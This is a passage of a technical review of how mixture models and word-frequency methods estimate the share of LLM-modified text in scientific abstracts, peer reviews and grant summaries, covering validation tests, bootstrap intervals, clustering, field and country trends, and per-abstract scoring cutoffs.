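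The approach also worked when Liang and colleagues built the reference text with LLaMA-2 or Claude 2.1. It estimated a true share of 25% as 26.3% with LLaMA-2 and 26.5% with Claude. The same model wrote both the reference text and the LLM part of the blend in each test, so the results show that the approach is not limited to ChatGPT, but not that a reference from one company's model works for text from another's.

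The proofreading tests check for the opposite risk, that the estimation method counts trivial corrections as substantial ones. When ChatGPT corrected only the grammar and typing errors in human reviews, the estimate rose from 1.5% to 2.2% for ICLR, from 0.9% to 1.5% for NeurIPS and from 2.3% to 3.0% for CoRL. In the later test on abstracts, it rose by about one point. Even proofreading every text added at most about one point, far too little to explain the 10.6% estimated for ICLR 2024.

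### Counting sentences that a classifier flags

An alternative to the mixture model is to label each sentence as human or LLM-written and count the labels. Liang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same blends. They trained one classifier by adapting BERT, an older language model that accounts for word order and context, to the same reference texts. They also tried three ready-made detectors.

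The mixture model's largest error was 1.8 percentage points on the familiar data from ICLR and 2.4 points on the unfamiliar data from NeurIPS and CoRL. BERT's largest errors were 6.2 and 11.2 points, both at a true share of 25%, which it estimated at 18.8% for ICLR and 13.8% for NeurIPS. BERT did better than the mixture model at low shares. For example, it estimated a true share of 5% at ICLR as 4.7%, while the mixture model estimated 6.2%.

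This comparison is partly unfair to BERT. If a classifier misses a constant fraction of LLM sentences, its estimates also rise in a straight line with the true share, and the blends can correct them in the same way. Correcting with the line through BERT's ICLR endpoints raises its estimate for a true share of 10% from 8.0% to 9.7%. The mixture model's advantage is clearer when the corpus changes. Using the ICLR lines to correct the estimates for the NeurIPS blend with 25% LLM text gives 17.9% for BERT and 25.9% for the mixture model.

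The ready-made detectors did much worse. Whatever the true share of LLM text, RADAR labelled about 99% of sentences as LLM text, Fast-DetectGPT labelled 10% to 13%, and Deepfake Text Detect labelled fewer than 1%. A later test on computer science papers, in Weixin Liang's dissertation *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, had similar results. As the true share rose from 0 to 25%, the share labelled by Deepfake Text Detect rose only from 57% to 63%, and the shares labelled by the other two barely changed.

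These detectors dated from early 2024 and had to judge single sentences, which contain little evidence. The comparison shows that the mixture model was the better choice at the time, but it does not show how current commercial detectors perform on whole abstracts.

### Edited text and higher shares

Each sentence in the blends was written entirely by a human or entirely by an LLM. Authors often combine the two, for example by asking an LLM to rewrite a paragraph they drafted. The blends also contain at most 25% LLM text, a range that suited the first years after ChatGPT's release better than it suits fields where LLM use has since become widespread.

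The dissertation extends the proofreading test on abstracts to two heavier kinds of LLM help. In one, an LLM restructured the abstracts, rewriting and reorganising the text but keeping the ideas. In the other, it generated them from a few bullet points. Estimates for the generated abstracts reached 97%, so the model can detect a very high share when an LLM has written everything. Estimates for the restructured abstracts were only about 50%, although an LLM had reworked all of them.

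Thorough rewriting meets the definition of LLM-modified text, so the model misses about half of this kind of modification. For example, suppose the estimate rises linearly from 2.4% for human abstracts to 50% for fully restructured ones. An estimate of 22% would then correspond to a true share of about 41% if authors used LLMs only for restructuring. If they mostly had LLMs draft text from notes, the true share would be much closer to 22%.

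The dissertation concludes that the estimates should serve as a lower bound. That is reasonable for a high estimate that comes largely from rewritten text, but not in every case. The model estimates 2% or 3% for abstracts that contain no LLM text, and in the peer-review tests a GPT-3.5 reference overestimated the share of GPT-4 text. The study of papers also used a GPT-3.5 reference. Learning q from rewritten text could count rewriting more fully, but the model would then fit text that an LLM had drafted from notes less well. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* uses LLM rates from rephrased text.

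Another weakness of all the tests so far is that the same researchers devised both the reference texts and the test texts, and had to guess how authors use LLMs for both. In the peer-review study, Liang and colleagues call their imitation of reviewers' practices a "best-effort approximation". Trying a second prompt helps, but the researchers wrote that prompt too. A more direct check would use text whose authors recorded what an LLM had done to it, but none of these tests does.

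The dissertation also repeats the estimates for real computer science abstracts with reference text from two newer models, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and finds similar upward trends. Because the true share of modified text in those abstracts is unknown, this agreement supports the trend but does not show whether the estimated shares are accurate.

### An independent test in Japanese

Koshiba and Ida-Kimura (2026) rebuilt the method for Japanese text and newer models in *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects*, which studies summaries of research projects that won Japanese government grants. They took 49,683 summaries from the fiscal years 2018 to 2021 and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduce them to bullet points. Qwen3 and Swallow, a Japanese version of Llama 3.1, then turned the points back into prose.

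Koshiba and Ida-Kimura estimated α separately for each summary, using word rates learned from other projects. The estimates averaged 14.9% for human summaries, where the correct value is 0%, and 88.8% for LLM summaries, where it is 100%. As in other tests, low values were overestimated and high values underestimated, but the errors were much larger than in Liang and colleagues' tests.

Much of the difference may come from estimating α one summary at a time. Estimates for such short texts are very noisy, and because α cannot fall below zero, the noise can only push the estimate for a human text upwards. Averaging the estimates keeps that bias, whereas pooling all the sentences before estimating α, as Liang and colleagues did, would let many of the errors cancel. The Japanese results are therefore stronger evidence against estimating α for single documents than against using the method on large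 collections.

Summaries of grants that began in fiscal year 2022 also provide a rare check on the calibration, because researchers wrote them by about April 2022, before ChatGPT. The average estimate for these summaries was 18.3%, which a line through the calibration points of 14.9% and 88.8% corrects to about 5%. The true share should be close to zero, so a correction based on tens of thousands of texts of known origin still left an error of about five percentage points on real text from the following year.

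The average α for 2026 was 39.0%, or about 33% after the same correction. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura's main method was a BERT classifier, which classified about 99.7% of the test summaries correctly and labelled 19.2% of the 2026 summaries as LLM-written. The two figures can differ because the average α can include partial use, while the classifier gives each summary a yes-or-no label. Both estimates changed little from 2022 to 2024, rose in 2025 and rose much more steeply in 2026.

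## What the bootstrap confidence intervals cover

The published estimates have confidence intervals much narrower than the errors in the tests on known text. For computer science abstracts in September 2024, Liang and colleagues estimated α at 22.5%, with a 95% interval of 21.7% to 23.3%. That is 0.8 percentage points on either side, while their tests on blends of known text had errors of up to 3.5 points. The interval is narrower because it covers only sampling error, which is how much the estimate would vary between samples of sentences.

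### Resampling the sentences

Liang and colleagues calculated the interval with the bootstrap, which uses a single sample to estimate how much results would vary between samples. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw sentences at random from the corpus, with replacement, until the draw is as large as the corpus.
2. Estimate α from the draw.
3. Repeat both steps many times (1,000 times in the 2025 study).
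4. Sort the 1,000 estimates and discard the lowest 25 and the highest 25. The range of the rest is the 95% confidence interval.

"With replacement" means the same sentence can appear in a draw more than once. A typical draw leaves out about 37% of the sentences and includes others two or three times, so each draw gives a slightly different α.

In the earlier one-word example, the word occurs in 180 of 10,000 sentences, which gives an α of 20%. In 95% of draws, the count falls between about 154 and 206. With the one-word formula, these counts give estimates of 13.5% and 26.5%, which matches the margin of 6.5 points given earlier.

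The bootstrap takes little computation for this estimator. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, which follows Liang and colleagues' procedure, calculates the probabilities P and Q once for each sentence, reuses them in every draw, and repeats only the search for α. Using more draws hardly changes the width of the interval but makes its endpoints steadier. *An introduction and tutorial to model-based clustering in education* (2023) recommends at least 999 draws for confidence intervals, and Liang and colleagues used 30,000 in their study of peer reviews.

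The same tutorial warns that standard errors from formulas tend to be unstable for mixture models. That warning matters less here, because p and q are fixed and α is the only unknown. With many sentences and an estimate well above zero, the second derivative given earlier leads to nearly the same interval:

α ± 1.96 / √(−L″(α)).

For the two-word example, this formula gives the 4.9-point margin quoted earlier. The bootstrap has other advantages, since its limits cannot fall below zero and a researcher can adapt it by resampling something other than sentences.

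*AI evaluation may bias perceptions* also reports the midpoint of the interval as its estimate of α. The midpoint is almost identical to the maximum-likelihood estimate when α is large, but can be too high when α is near zero. If the maximum-likelihood estimate is 0% and the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 1%, the reported figure is 0.5%.

### Sample size

The interval narrows with the square root of the sample size, and the 2025 results follow this rule closely. Liang and colleagues used 2,000 abstracts a month in computer science and an average of 708 in electrical engineering and systems science. The margin for computer science is 0.8 points, so the margin for the smaller sample should be 0.8 × √(2,000/708), or about 1.3 points. The published interval for electrical engineering and systems science in September 2024 is 16.7% to 19.3%, a margin of 1.3 points.

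The 2,000 abstracts were about a quarter of the computer science papers posted in a month. For electrical engineering, statistics and the Nature portfolio, Liang and colleagues used every available paper, so they could not have drawn an unrepresentative sample of the month's papers. Because words are imperfect clues to who wrote a sentence, the estimate would still vary if similar authors had written a similar set of papers, and the intervals for these collections show by how much.

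### Sampling error and bias

The estimates for November 2022, when the true share was close to zero, show how much the interval leaves out.

| Collection | Estimated α, November 2022 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 2.4% | 2.1–2.7% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 2.9% | 2.3–3.5% |
| Mathematics | 2.5% | 2.1–2.9% |
| Nature portfolio | 3.4% | 2.8–4.0% |

None of the four intervals comes near zero. The error is a bias that pushes every sample in the same direction, so resampling the same sentences reproduces it in every draw. A larger sample would not remove it either. With four times as many abstracts, the interval for computer science would probably shrink to about 2.25–2.55%, which excludes the true value even more firmly. Liang and colleagues' 2024 study of papers estimated 3.1% for the Nature portfolio in the same month. The 2025 study used about three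 times as many Nature papers per month, and its estimate was no closer to zero.

Liang and colleagues tested their method on 33 blends of human and LLM peer reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and CoRL, each with a known share of LLM text, and published an interval for each blend. If sampling error were the only error, about 31 of the intervals should contain the true share. Only 12 do, including one where it lies on the boundary. Most of the 12 are for blends with 10% to 20% LLM text, where the bias happens to be small.

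A narrow interval therefore shows that the sample was large enough, but not that the estimate is accurate. Liang and colleagues use narrow intervals to justify their sample sizes.

### Sentences from the same abstract

The interval can be too narrow even as a measure of sampling error. Sentences from one abstract usually have the same authors, who probably used the same LLM for several of them or didn't use one at all. Eight sentences from one abstract therefore provide less information about LLM use than eight sentences from eight abstracts. A bootstrap that draws sentences separately treats both sets as equally informative.

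Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes the standard correction for grouped texts. It multiplies the variance by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1).

B is the number of sentences per abstract. The correlation ρ is 0 if sentences from the same abstract are no more alike than sentences from different abstracts, and 1 if all the sentences in an abstract contribute identical evidence. The interval widens by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect.

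Suppose that each abstract has 8 sentences and that ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 7 = 3.1, and its square root is about 1.8. The 16,000 sentences in 2,000 abstracts would carry about as much information as 5,200 independent ones. If Liang and colleagues resampled sentences, correcting for this would widen the interval for September 2024 from 21.7–23.3% to about 21.1–23.9%. If ρ were 1, its maximum, the margin of error would be about ±2.3 percentage points.

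Liang and colleagues appear to have resampled sentences. Their 2025 article treats sentences as the data points and gives the number of draws, but its description of the intervals does not say which unit was drawn. According to its instructions, their released code takes a file with one sentence per row. The required format has no label for the source paper, so the program cannot keep the sentences of an abstract together. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* follows their procedure and also draws individual sentences.

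The width of the published interval also suggests that the bootstrap resampled sentences rather than abstracts. The published margin is 0.8 percentage points. If the source of all 16,000 sentences were known and the sentences were independent, sampling error alone would give a margin of about 0.65 points. If authors used an LLM for whole abstracts or not at all, resampling abstracts would give about 1.8 points. A margin of 0.8 from resampled abstracts would be plausible only if LLM-modified sentences were scattered almost at random across abstracts.

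The problem is worse for longer texts. The September 2024 interval for computer science introductions is 19.2–20.0%, half as wide as the one for abstracts, which suggests it was computed from about four times as many sentences. With 32 sentences per introduction and the same ρ of 0.3, the design effect would be 10.3, and the margin would rise from 0.4 to 1.3 points. The corrected margin for abstracts is 1.4 points, so the extra sentences would have added very little precision.

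The true value of ρ is unknown, and 0.3 may be too high. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) studies a different task, with 1,200 comparisons of language models' research proposals in 200 groups of six. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.05 to 0.12.

A researcher can avoid guessing ρ by resampling whole abstracts, which is called the cluster bootstrap. Each draw contains 2,000 abstracts, some repeated, with all their sentences. In Anglin's simulations with about three texts per person and a ρ of about 0.1, 95% intervals from the ordinary bootstrap contained the true value only about 92% of the time. The cluster bootstrap came close to 95% after a small adjustment for extreme proportions. It performed worse with few people and about 30 texts per person, but Anglin tested at most 50 people, far fewer than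 the 2,000 abstracts in a month of computer science.

Clustering makes little difference to the conclusion that LLM use rose, because the increase is many times the width of any of these intervals. It matters more for comparisons between groups. For example, Liang and colleagues estimated α at 22.9% for authors who post preprints often and 20.0% for those who post fewer. The margin of error on this 2.9-point difference is about 1.4 points if we treat sentences as independent, but about 2.5 points with the illustrative design effect. With the larger margin, the difference could be close to zero.

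### Error in the reference rates

The bootstrap described in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* also treats p and q as exact, although researchers estimate them from a limited amount of reference text. Suppose that the rates in the one-word example, 1% for human sentences and 5% for LLM sentences, came from 5,000 reference sentences of each type. At 95% confidence, the human rate would have a margin of 0.28 points and the LLM rate a margin of 0.60 points. These errors would shift α by up to 5.5 and 3.0 points respectively. Combined with the 6.5 points from the corpus itself, they give

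√(6.5² + 5.5² + 3.0²) ≈ 9.0 points.

A larger corpus reduces only the first term. With a million sentences in the corpus and the same reference texts, the margin would still be about 6.3 points.

The omission is probably minor for the largest fields in the 2025 study. With up to 2,000 papers from each month of 2020, a field could have as many as 24,000 human reference abstracts. If both sets of reference texts are twelve times as large as the corpus, the margin in the one-word example grows by only about 2%. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* has at most 2,000 reference abstracts for each combination of country and field. If the reference sets are the same size as the corpus, the margin grows by about 21%. These percentages would differ somewhat for a model with thousands of words, but the omission would still matter more when the reference sets are smaller.

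Errors in the rates p and q are also hard to see in a graph. Every monthly estimate for a field uses the same rates, so an error in them tends to move the whole series up or down, and the curve can look smooth even when the rates are wrong.

A researcher can include this error by resampling the reference texts as well. Each round draws human reference papers with replacement, along with the LLM versions generated from them, and recounts the words to get new values of p and q. It then resamples abstracts from the corpus and estimates α with those values. The middle 95% of the estimates gives an interval that accounts for sampling error from the limited size of both the corpus and the reference sets. The interval still leaves out any bias from reference texts that come from the wrong period or the wrong LLM, because every round draws from those same texts.

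### Subtracting the false-positive level

If we take the November 2022 estimate of 2.4% as the false-positive level and subtract it from 22.5%, the increase for computer science abstracts is 20.1 percentage points. The margin of error for this difference is about 0.9 points if sentences are independent, and about 1.5 with the illustrative design effect. Liang and colleagues got 19% by subtraction, which implies a false-positive level of 3% to 4%. That is closer to the largest errors in their tests than to the November estimate.

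The false-positive level has to be measured on the same kind of text as the estimate. In *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, the average estimate from pooled word rates for 2021 publications was 4.4%, but it was below 1% in mathematics and about 17% in economics and management. Subtracting the 4.4% average from the economics and management estimate would leave more than 12% apparent LLM text in papers published before ChatGPT. Subtracting the field's own 2021 level would avoid this error.

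The false-positive level also has to stay constant over time. For NeurIPS reviews written before ChatGPT, Liang and colleagues estimated 1.4% in 2020 and 1.9% in 2022, with margins of 0.1 and 0.2 points. Sampling error does not easily explain this change, so the false-positive level probably drifted by about half a point in two years. Drift of that size hardly affects an increase of 20 points, but it can account for a small one. In reviews for Nature portfolio journals, the estimate rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023. The two intervals do not overlap, so sampling error does not easily explain this rise either, but ordinary drift could produce it. Liang and colleagues' conclusion that there was no significant evidence of LLM use in these reviews is therefore reasonable.

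Even with a constant false-positive level, the difference is not exactly the share of LLM-modified sentences. False positives come only from human sentences, which become a smaller part of the corpus as LLM use grows. If the method counted 2.4% of human sentences and every LLM sentence, an estimate of 22.5% would correspond to a true share of

(22.5 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4) ≈ 20.6%.

The method may also miss some LLM text. If the slope of 0.87 from the ICLR tests applies here, the true share would be 20.1/0.87, or about 23.1%. The original estimate of 22.5% would then be closer to the true share than the 20.1% left after subtraction.

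## What the mixture model found in preprints and journals

Liang and colleagues (2025) divided 1,121,912 papers into seven collections: five arXiv fields, bioRxiv and the Nature portfolio. They drew up to 2,000 papers a month from each collection and estimated α separately for each month up to September 2024. They did not smooth the results, so the steady rise does not come from averaging neighbouring months.

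The rise began about five months after ChatGPT's release. Liang and colleagues attribute the delay to the time scientists took to adopt the tool. The time between writing a paper and posting it may also have contributed.

### Fields up to September 2024

The table shows the two fields with the fastest growth and the two collections with the slowest. The February figures come from Liang and colleagues' 2024 study of papers, which used the same method.

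| Collection | Abstracts, February 2024 | Abstracts, September 2024 | Introductions, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 17.5% | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 14.4% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Nature portfolio | 6.3% | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Mathematics | 4.9% | 7.7% | 4.1% |

The gap of about 15 percentage points between computer science and mathematics is far larger than any error in the tests on known text. The ranking of mathematics and the Nature portfolio is less certain, because the estimates for their abstracts differ by only 1.2 points. Nature portfolio papers go through months of peer review before publication, so those published in September 2024 reflect how scientists were writing some time earlier. This delay may explain part of the portfolio's low figure, since preprints appear sooner.

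Liang and colleagues suggest that computer scientists use LLMs more because they are more familiar with them and are under pressure to publish quickly. The estimates are consistent with either explanation. Authors in different fields may also use LLMs in different ways. Because the model misses about half of restructured text, a field whose authors mostly use LLMs to reword text would have a lower α than one whose authors mostly use them to write drafts, even if LLM use were equally common in both.

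In computer science, the estimate rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month from the end of the initial delay to February 2024, then by about 0.7 points a month until September. Growth may have slowed because most authors who wanted help from an LLM already had it. The method may also have begun to miss more LLM text as authors moved to newer models or removed words that readers associated with ChatGPT.

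The share of modified text is less certain than the trend. Holzwarth and colleagues list another mixture-model estimate for computer science, 35% for January 2024, which is about twice Liang and colleagues' figure for February.

### Sections of a paper

α was higher in abstracts than in introductions by 2.9 points in computer science and 3.6 points in mathematics. In the other two collections, it was slightly higher in introductions. Liang and colleagues used separate word rates for abstracts and introductions, each with its own error of up to 3.5 points, so these differences may not be real.

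Liang and colleagues found that the lower estimates for methods and experiments, mentioned earlier for computer science, also held in electrical engineering. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in biomedical papers, where α was substantially lower in methods and results than in introductions and discussions. This may be because authors ask for less help with technical sections, or because an LLM changes fewer words when it edits a standard description of a procedure.

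### Which computer science papers had higher estimates

Liang and colleagues also divided computer science papers into pairs of groups and estimated α for each group. The figures below are for abstracts in September 2024 unless stated otherwise.

**Frequent posting.** The estimate was 22.9% for papers whose first author had posted at least three first-authored preprints in 2023, and 20.0% for the rest. Sampling error could explain much of this difference, but the gap was similar in introductions (20.9% against 17.8%) and in abstracts from February 2024 (19.3% against 15.6%). The pattern also held within computer vision, machine learning and language processing, so differences between these subfields do not explain it.

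Liang and colleagues suggest that competition leads prolific authors to use LLMs to save time. But authors could also have posted more because LLMs made writing faster. Grouping authors by their output in 2023 does not rule this out, because many of them could already have been using ChatGPT that year. Career stage or the size of a research group could affect both output and LLM use.

**Similarity to other papers.** The researchers converted each computer science abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured its distance to the nearest other abstract. The estimated share of text modified by LLMs was 23.0% in the half of papers with the shortest distances and 18.7% in the other half. LLMs may make papers more alike, or authors in crowded research areas may use LLMs more because they are racing to publish.

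To compare these explanations, Liang and colleagues measured how close papers with high and low estimated LLM use were to papers from 2022. The distances were similar, which suggests that both groups worked in equally crowded areas before LLMs became common. The groups differed more when papers from 2023 were compared with one another. The researchers take this as suggestive evidence that LLM use itself increases similarity. A topic that became popular during 2023 could produce a similar pattern, especially if it attracted people who already used LLMs. Embeddings can also reflect wording as well as subject matter, so greater similarity doesn't necessarily mean that the ideas had converged.

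Papers of up to 5,000 words, including appendices, had an α of 22.0%, compared with 19.3% for longer ones. The difference appeared in computer vision and machine learning but not consistently in language processing, where the sample was small. Conferences usually limit the length of the main text, so a longer paper probably has a longer appendix. Liang and colleagues suggest that researchers who do more comprehensive work rely less on LLMs, and that those trying to produce more papers rely on them more. Word counts alone are not enough to determine whether thoroughness, haste or the type of research is responsible.

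The differences are 4.3 points for similarity and 2.7 points for length. With the illustrative design effect from the previous section, their margins of error would be about 1.7 and 1.9 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain either difference.

### Countries and language

On bioRxiv, estimates were higher for papers from China and continental Europe than for those from North America and the UK. In computer science, all four regions had reached similar levels by September 2024, although China had the largest relative increase after Liang and colleagues adjusted for false positives. Africa and South America had too few papers to analyse.

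Liu and colleagues found a clearer pattern in the introductions and discussions of biomedical papers. Between 2021 and 2024, α rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking ones. Between 2021–2022 and 2023–2024, average α rose by 3.5 percentage points in the Netherlands, which ranks first for English proficiency as a second language in the index they used, and by 10.2 points in China, which ranks 91st. Across countries, α tended to rise more where proficiency was lower (rank correlation −0.65).

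Help with English is a plausible reason, but countries also differ in research funding, career incentives and mix of subjects. After Liu and colleagues adjusted for the journal, the subfield and several features of each paper, the increase was still about 2 points larger in non-English-speaking countries. Their data record where authors work, which is an imperfect guide to their first language. Many scientists in English-speaking countries grew up speaking another language, and if they use LLMs more than their colleagues do, the true difference between native and non-native speakers is larger than the difference between countries.

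National differences in writing style also affect the estimates. When *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* applied one pooled set of word rates to publications from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the average α was about 9% for the United States and at most 1% for Russia. For 2025 publications, compared with estimates based on each group's own word rates, the same pooled rates overestimated LLM use in English-speaking countries and, to a lesser extent, China. They underestimated it in Russia, Brazil, Japan and eastern Europe.

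This could explain why English-speaking countries had the higher α in Liu and colleagues' data before ChatGPT. Comparing increases removes a constant difference in style, so the increases of 15.5 and 11.4 points are better evidence about LLM use than the 2024 levels.

### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

The newest papers Liang and colleagues analyzed date from September 2024, more than two years ago, so their estimates of 22.5% for computer science and 7.7% for mathematics don't describe current writing. Later mixture-model studies provide some newer figures, but for fewer separate fields.

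Elazar and Antoniak's estimate of 18.9% for computer science in 2025 is below the September 2024 figure, but their sample excluded some kinds of paper, so the lower figure does not show that LLM use fell.

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, applied the mixture model to 5.2 million abstracts published in 5,114 leading journals between January 2021 and June 2025. They based their estimates only on adjectives, as in the original study of peer reviews. The estimated share of text modified by language models grew fastest in the physical sciences, which here include computer science, mathematics and engineering, and relatively slowly in the social sciences. It also grew faster in journals that publish at least half of their papers open access, and in non-English-speaking countries, above all China.

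He and Bu present most of the levels in graphs, but they report that α was about 40 times the rate at which authors disclosed using AI in the first quarter of 2025. That rate was 0.43%, which implies an α of about 17% across all fields. Their estimates had correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 with two other measures based on word frequencies. This supports the timing of the rise but not the level, since two series can be almost perfectly correlated even if one is always twice as high as the other.

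Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, estimated α for biomedical papers in PubMed Central. The average rose from 5% in 2021 to 19% in 2025. It was higher for young scientists, those in engineering-related fields and those in non-English-speaking countries.

That 19% is no higher than Liu and colleagues' estimate for non-English-speaking countries in 2024. The samples or the sections analysed may differ, but other evidence suggests that LLM use kept growing. Holzwarth and colleagues' document share for biomedical papers, for example, rose from 52% in 2024 to 89% in December 2025. The sentence share could have stayed stable as use grew if the additional users had LLMs modify only small parts of their papers. Or word rates learned from older LLMs may no longer fit the text that newer ones produce.

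The newest estimates for a single field come from a different model and are shares of documents. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that LLMs played some part in writing 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026, with margins of 8 to 10 percentage points. The study calibrates its marker words on papers whose authors declared using an LLM, mostly for grammar, clarity or language editing.

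A simpler calculation in the same study resembles the one-word formula. By 2025, the marker words were 2.6 times as common as expected. Dividing this excess by the excess in the declared papers gives 61%, close to the main estimate. Abstracts alone gave 75% for 2025. The margin was wide, at 16 points, because an abstract has about a thirtieth as much text as a full paper.

### Scores for single abstracts

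Several later studies examine how LLM use relates to a scientist's output, citations or grants, which requires a score for each text. They get this score by applying the mixture model to one document at a time, although the method was designed for large collections.

An abstract contains too few sentences for a precise score. The 7,200 human reference abstracts in Chen and colleagues' study average just under nine sentences. In an abstract of eight sentences, even a method that identified the source of every sentence perfectly could return only 0%, 12.5%, 25% and so on. A cutoff of 10% would require one modified sentence, and 15% would require two.

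Real word rates can also produce large errors. In *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, "notably" was roughly 60 times as likely to appear in abstracts that an LLM had rephrased as in the human originals. Suppose a scientist working without an LLM uses "notably" once in an eight-sentence abstract, and that this makes the sentence 60 times as probable under the LLM word rates as under the human ones. If each of the other seven sentences is twice as probable under the human rates, the estimate for the abstract is 24%. If each is ten times as probable under the human rates, the estimate is still 12%.

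Longer texts reduce this problem, so Liu and colleagues did not score abstracts and required at least 30 sentences from each paper's introduction and discussion.

Studies that do score single texts often classify those above a cutoff as LLM-assisted. The share of texts above the cutoff is not itself an estimate of the document share, β, because some human texts score above it and some assisted texts score below it. If p is the share of human texts above the cutoff, q the share of assisted texts above it, and f the share of all texts above it, the one-word formula applies again:

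β = (f − p) / (q − p).

Suppose 40% of abstracts score above the cutoff. If 20% of unmodified abstracts (p) and 90% of modified ones (q) score above it, then 29% of all abstracts were modified. If p is 5% and q is 60%, the share is 64%. The tests on blends of known text do not provide p and q, because they measured the error of α for thousands of sentences together. Researchers have to measure these rates separately, on single texts of known origin.

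### How studies chose their cutoffs

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues scored abstracts from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, an archive for the social sciences, law and the humanities. Their data end in June 2024. The scores of abstracts posted after ChatGPT's release had two peaks, one near zero and one well above it. They set the cutoff at 10%, roughly one standard deviation below the average of the higher group, and note that no accepted standard exists for choosing it.

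To support this choice, Kusumegi and colleagues compared the scores of abstracts from 2022 with those from 2023 onwards. Scores above about 10% had become more common and scores below it less common. This is good evidence that the distribution changed, but it does not show that LLM use becomes more likely than not at 10%.

If the scores of human abstracts did not change after 2022, a score that is equally common in both periods is also equally common among human and LLM-assisted abstracts, so it does not help tell them apart. If 20% of abstracts are LLM-assisted, an abstract at the cutoff has only a 20% chance of being one of them. For that chance to reach 50%, its score would have to be 1.6 times as common after 2022 as before. Many abstracts just above the cutoff are therefore probably human. Kusumegi and colleagues reached similar conclusions about groups of authors when they used other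 cutoffs, but that does not make the individual labels reliable.

Grant applications also show two peaks. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied abstracts from 2021 to 2025 from two US funding agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The data included all publicly released awards, plus confidential proposals from two large universities. To estimate the overall trend, they pooled abstracts from three months at a time. The estimates rose sharply from 2023 in both proposals and awards, and were lower on average for NIH than for NSF.

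When Qian and colleagues scored each abstract separately, the scores had two peaks, one near zero and one at about 10% to 15%. They interpret this as a split between researchers who hardly used LLMs and those who used them substantially. Short texts can produce two peaks without such a split. If every sentence had the same 12% chance of being modified and the method identified modified sentences perfectly, 36% of eight-sentence abstracts would score zero and 39% would score 12.5%. This effect is weaker in longer abstracts, so the split may be real, but the two peaks alone do not establish it.

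Text length also complicates comparisons between different kinds of document. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* reports that 3.31% of papers and 26.65% of reviews scored above 15% at the latest ICLR conference it covers. Reviews are much shorter than papers, so their scores vary more and cross a cutoff more often by chance, though reviewers may well have used LLMs more than authors did.

The figure for papers is also hard to reconcile with an α of about 20% in computer science abstracts and introductions. If only 3.31% of papers score above 15%, their average cannot exceed 17.8%, and it would reach that only if those papers scored 100% and all the others scored 15%. The real average is probably far lower. The methods and experiments sections probably account for part of the difference, since they contain less LLM-modified text. The study also applied word rates from abstracts to whole papers, which may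 have distorted the scores.

Chen and colleagues' November 2026 study includes the newest text, with abstracts published up to 23 September 2026. The average score was 23.8% when GPT-3.5 wrote the LLM reference texts and 45.3% when Qwen2.5, a newer model, wrote them. The study's 10% cutoff therefore means something different for each set of scores. The sample spans almost four years and includes only authors who published as first author in every one of them, so neither average is an estimate for 2026. The share of these authors whose average score was below 10% fell over time, which suggests that LLM use was still spreading.

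Zheng and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging the scores of all the papers each author published from 2023 to 2025. They classified 244,062 authors with averages above 15% as high users and 211,911 with averages below 5% as low users, leaving out those in between. The lower cutoff matches the average score of papers from 2021 and 2022, and the higher one is three times that average. The average doesn't show how many authors who don't use LLMs would exceed 15% by chance. Researchers could measure this rate, p, directly by applying the same cutoff to authors' papers from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and counting how many authors exceed it. Measuring q is harder, because it requires papers whose authors recorded how they used an LLM.

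## How the answer depends on the reference texts

Two estimates for computer science abstracts around the start of 2024 differ by a factor of two. Liang and colleagues (2024) estimated that LLMs had modified 17.5% of sentences in February. Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, estimated that about 35% of abstracts from the preceding months were in ChatGPT's style. Both studies used word frequencies in arXiv abstracts. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the prompts and models used to produce the LLM reference texts. Both studies generated those texts with GPT-3.5, so the prompts are the more likely cause.

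### How Geng and Trotta reached 35%

Geng and Trotta analysed the abstracts of one million arXiv papers submitted from May 2018 to January 2024. Authors can update an abstract years after posting it, so the researchers also used a copy of the metadata that predates ChatGPT. They divided the papers by date into 20 groups of about 50,000 and studied the four largest categories separately: computer science, mathematics, astrophysics and condensed matter physics.

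The researchers generated LLM text by giving GPT-3.5 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release with the instruction "Revise the following sentences". They chose a simple prompt because a detailed one would mix their own preferences with the model's tendencies. In computer science, revision raised the frequency of "significant" from 0.09 to 0.18 occurrences per abstract and lowered that of "is" from 2.01 to 1.73. In 2023, "significant" also became more common in real abstracts, and "is" became less common.

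Their model is the one-word equation, except that p, q and f are now average numbers of occurrences per abstract. Let s be the share of text that GPT-3.5 would have to revise to produce the observed frequencies. Then each word gives

f − p = s(q − p).

No single value of s fits every word exactly, so Geng and Trotta choose the one that minimises the sum of the squared errors:

s = Σ(f − p)(q − p) / Σ(q − p)².

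This is an average of the one-word estimates, weighted by (q − p)². A fall in a word's frequency counts as much as an equal rise, because squaring removes the sign. Common words get most of the weight. In computer science, "is" has about ten times the weight of "significant", although revision changes its frequency by a much smaller percentage.

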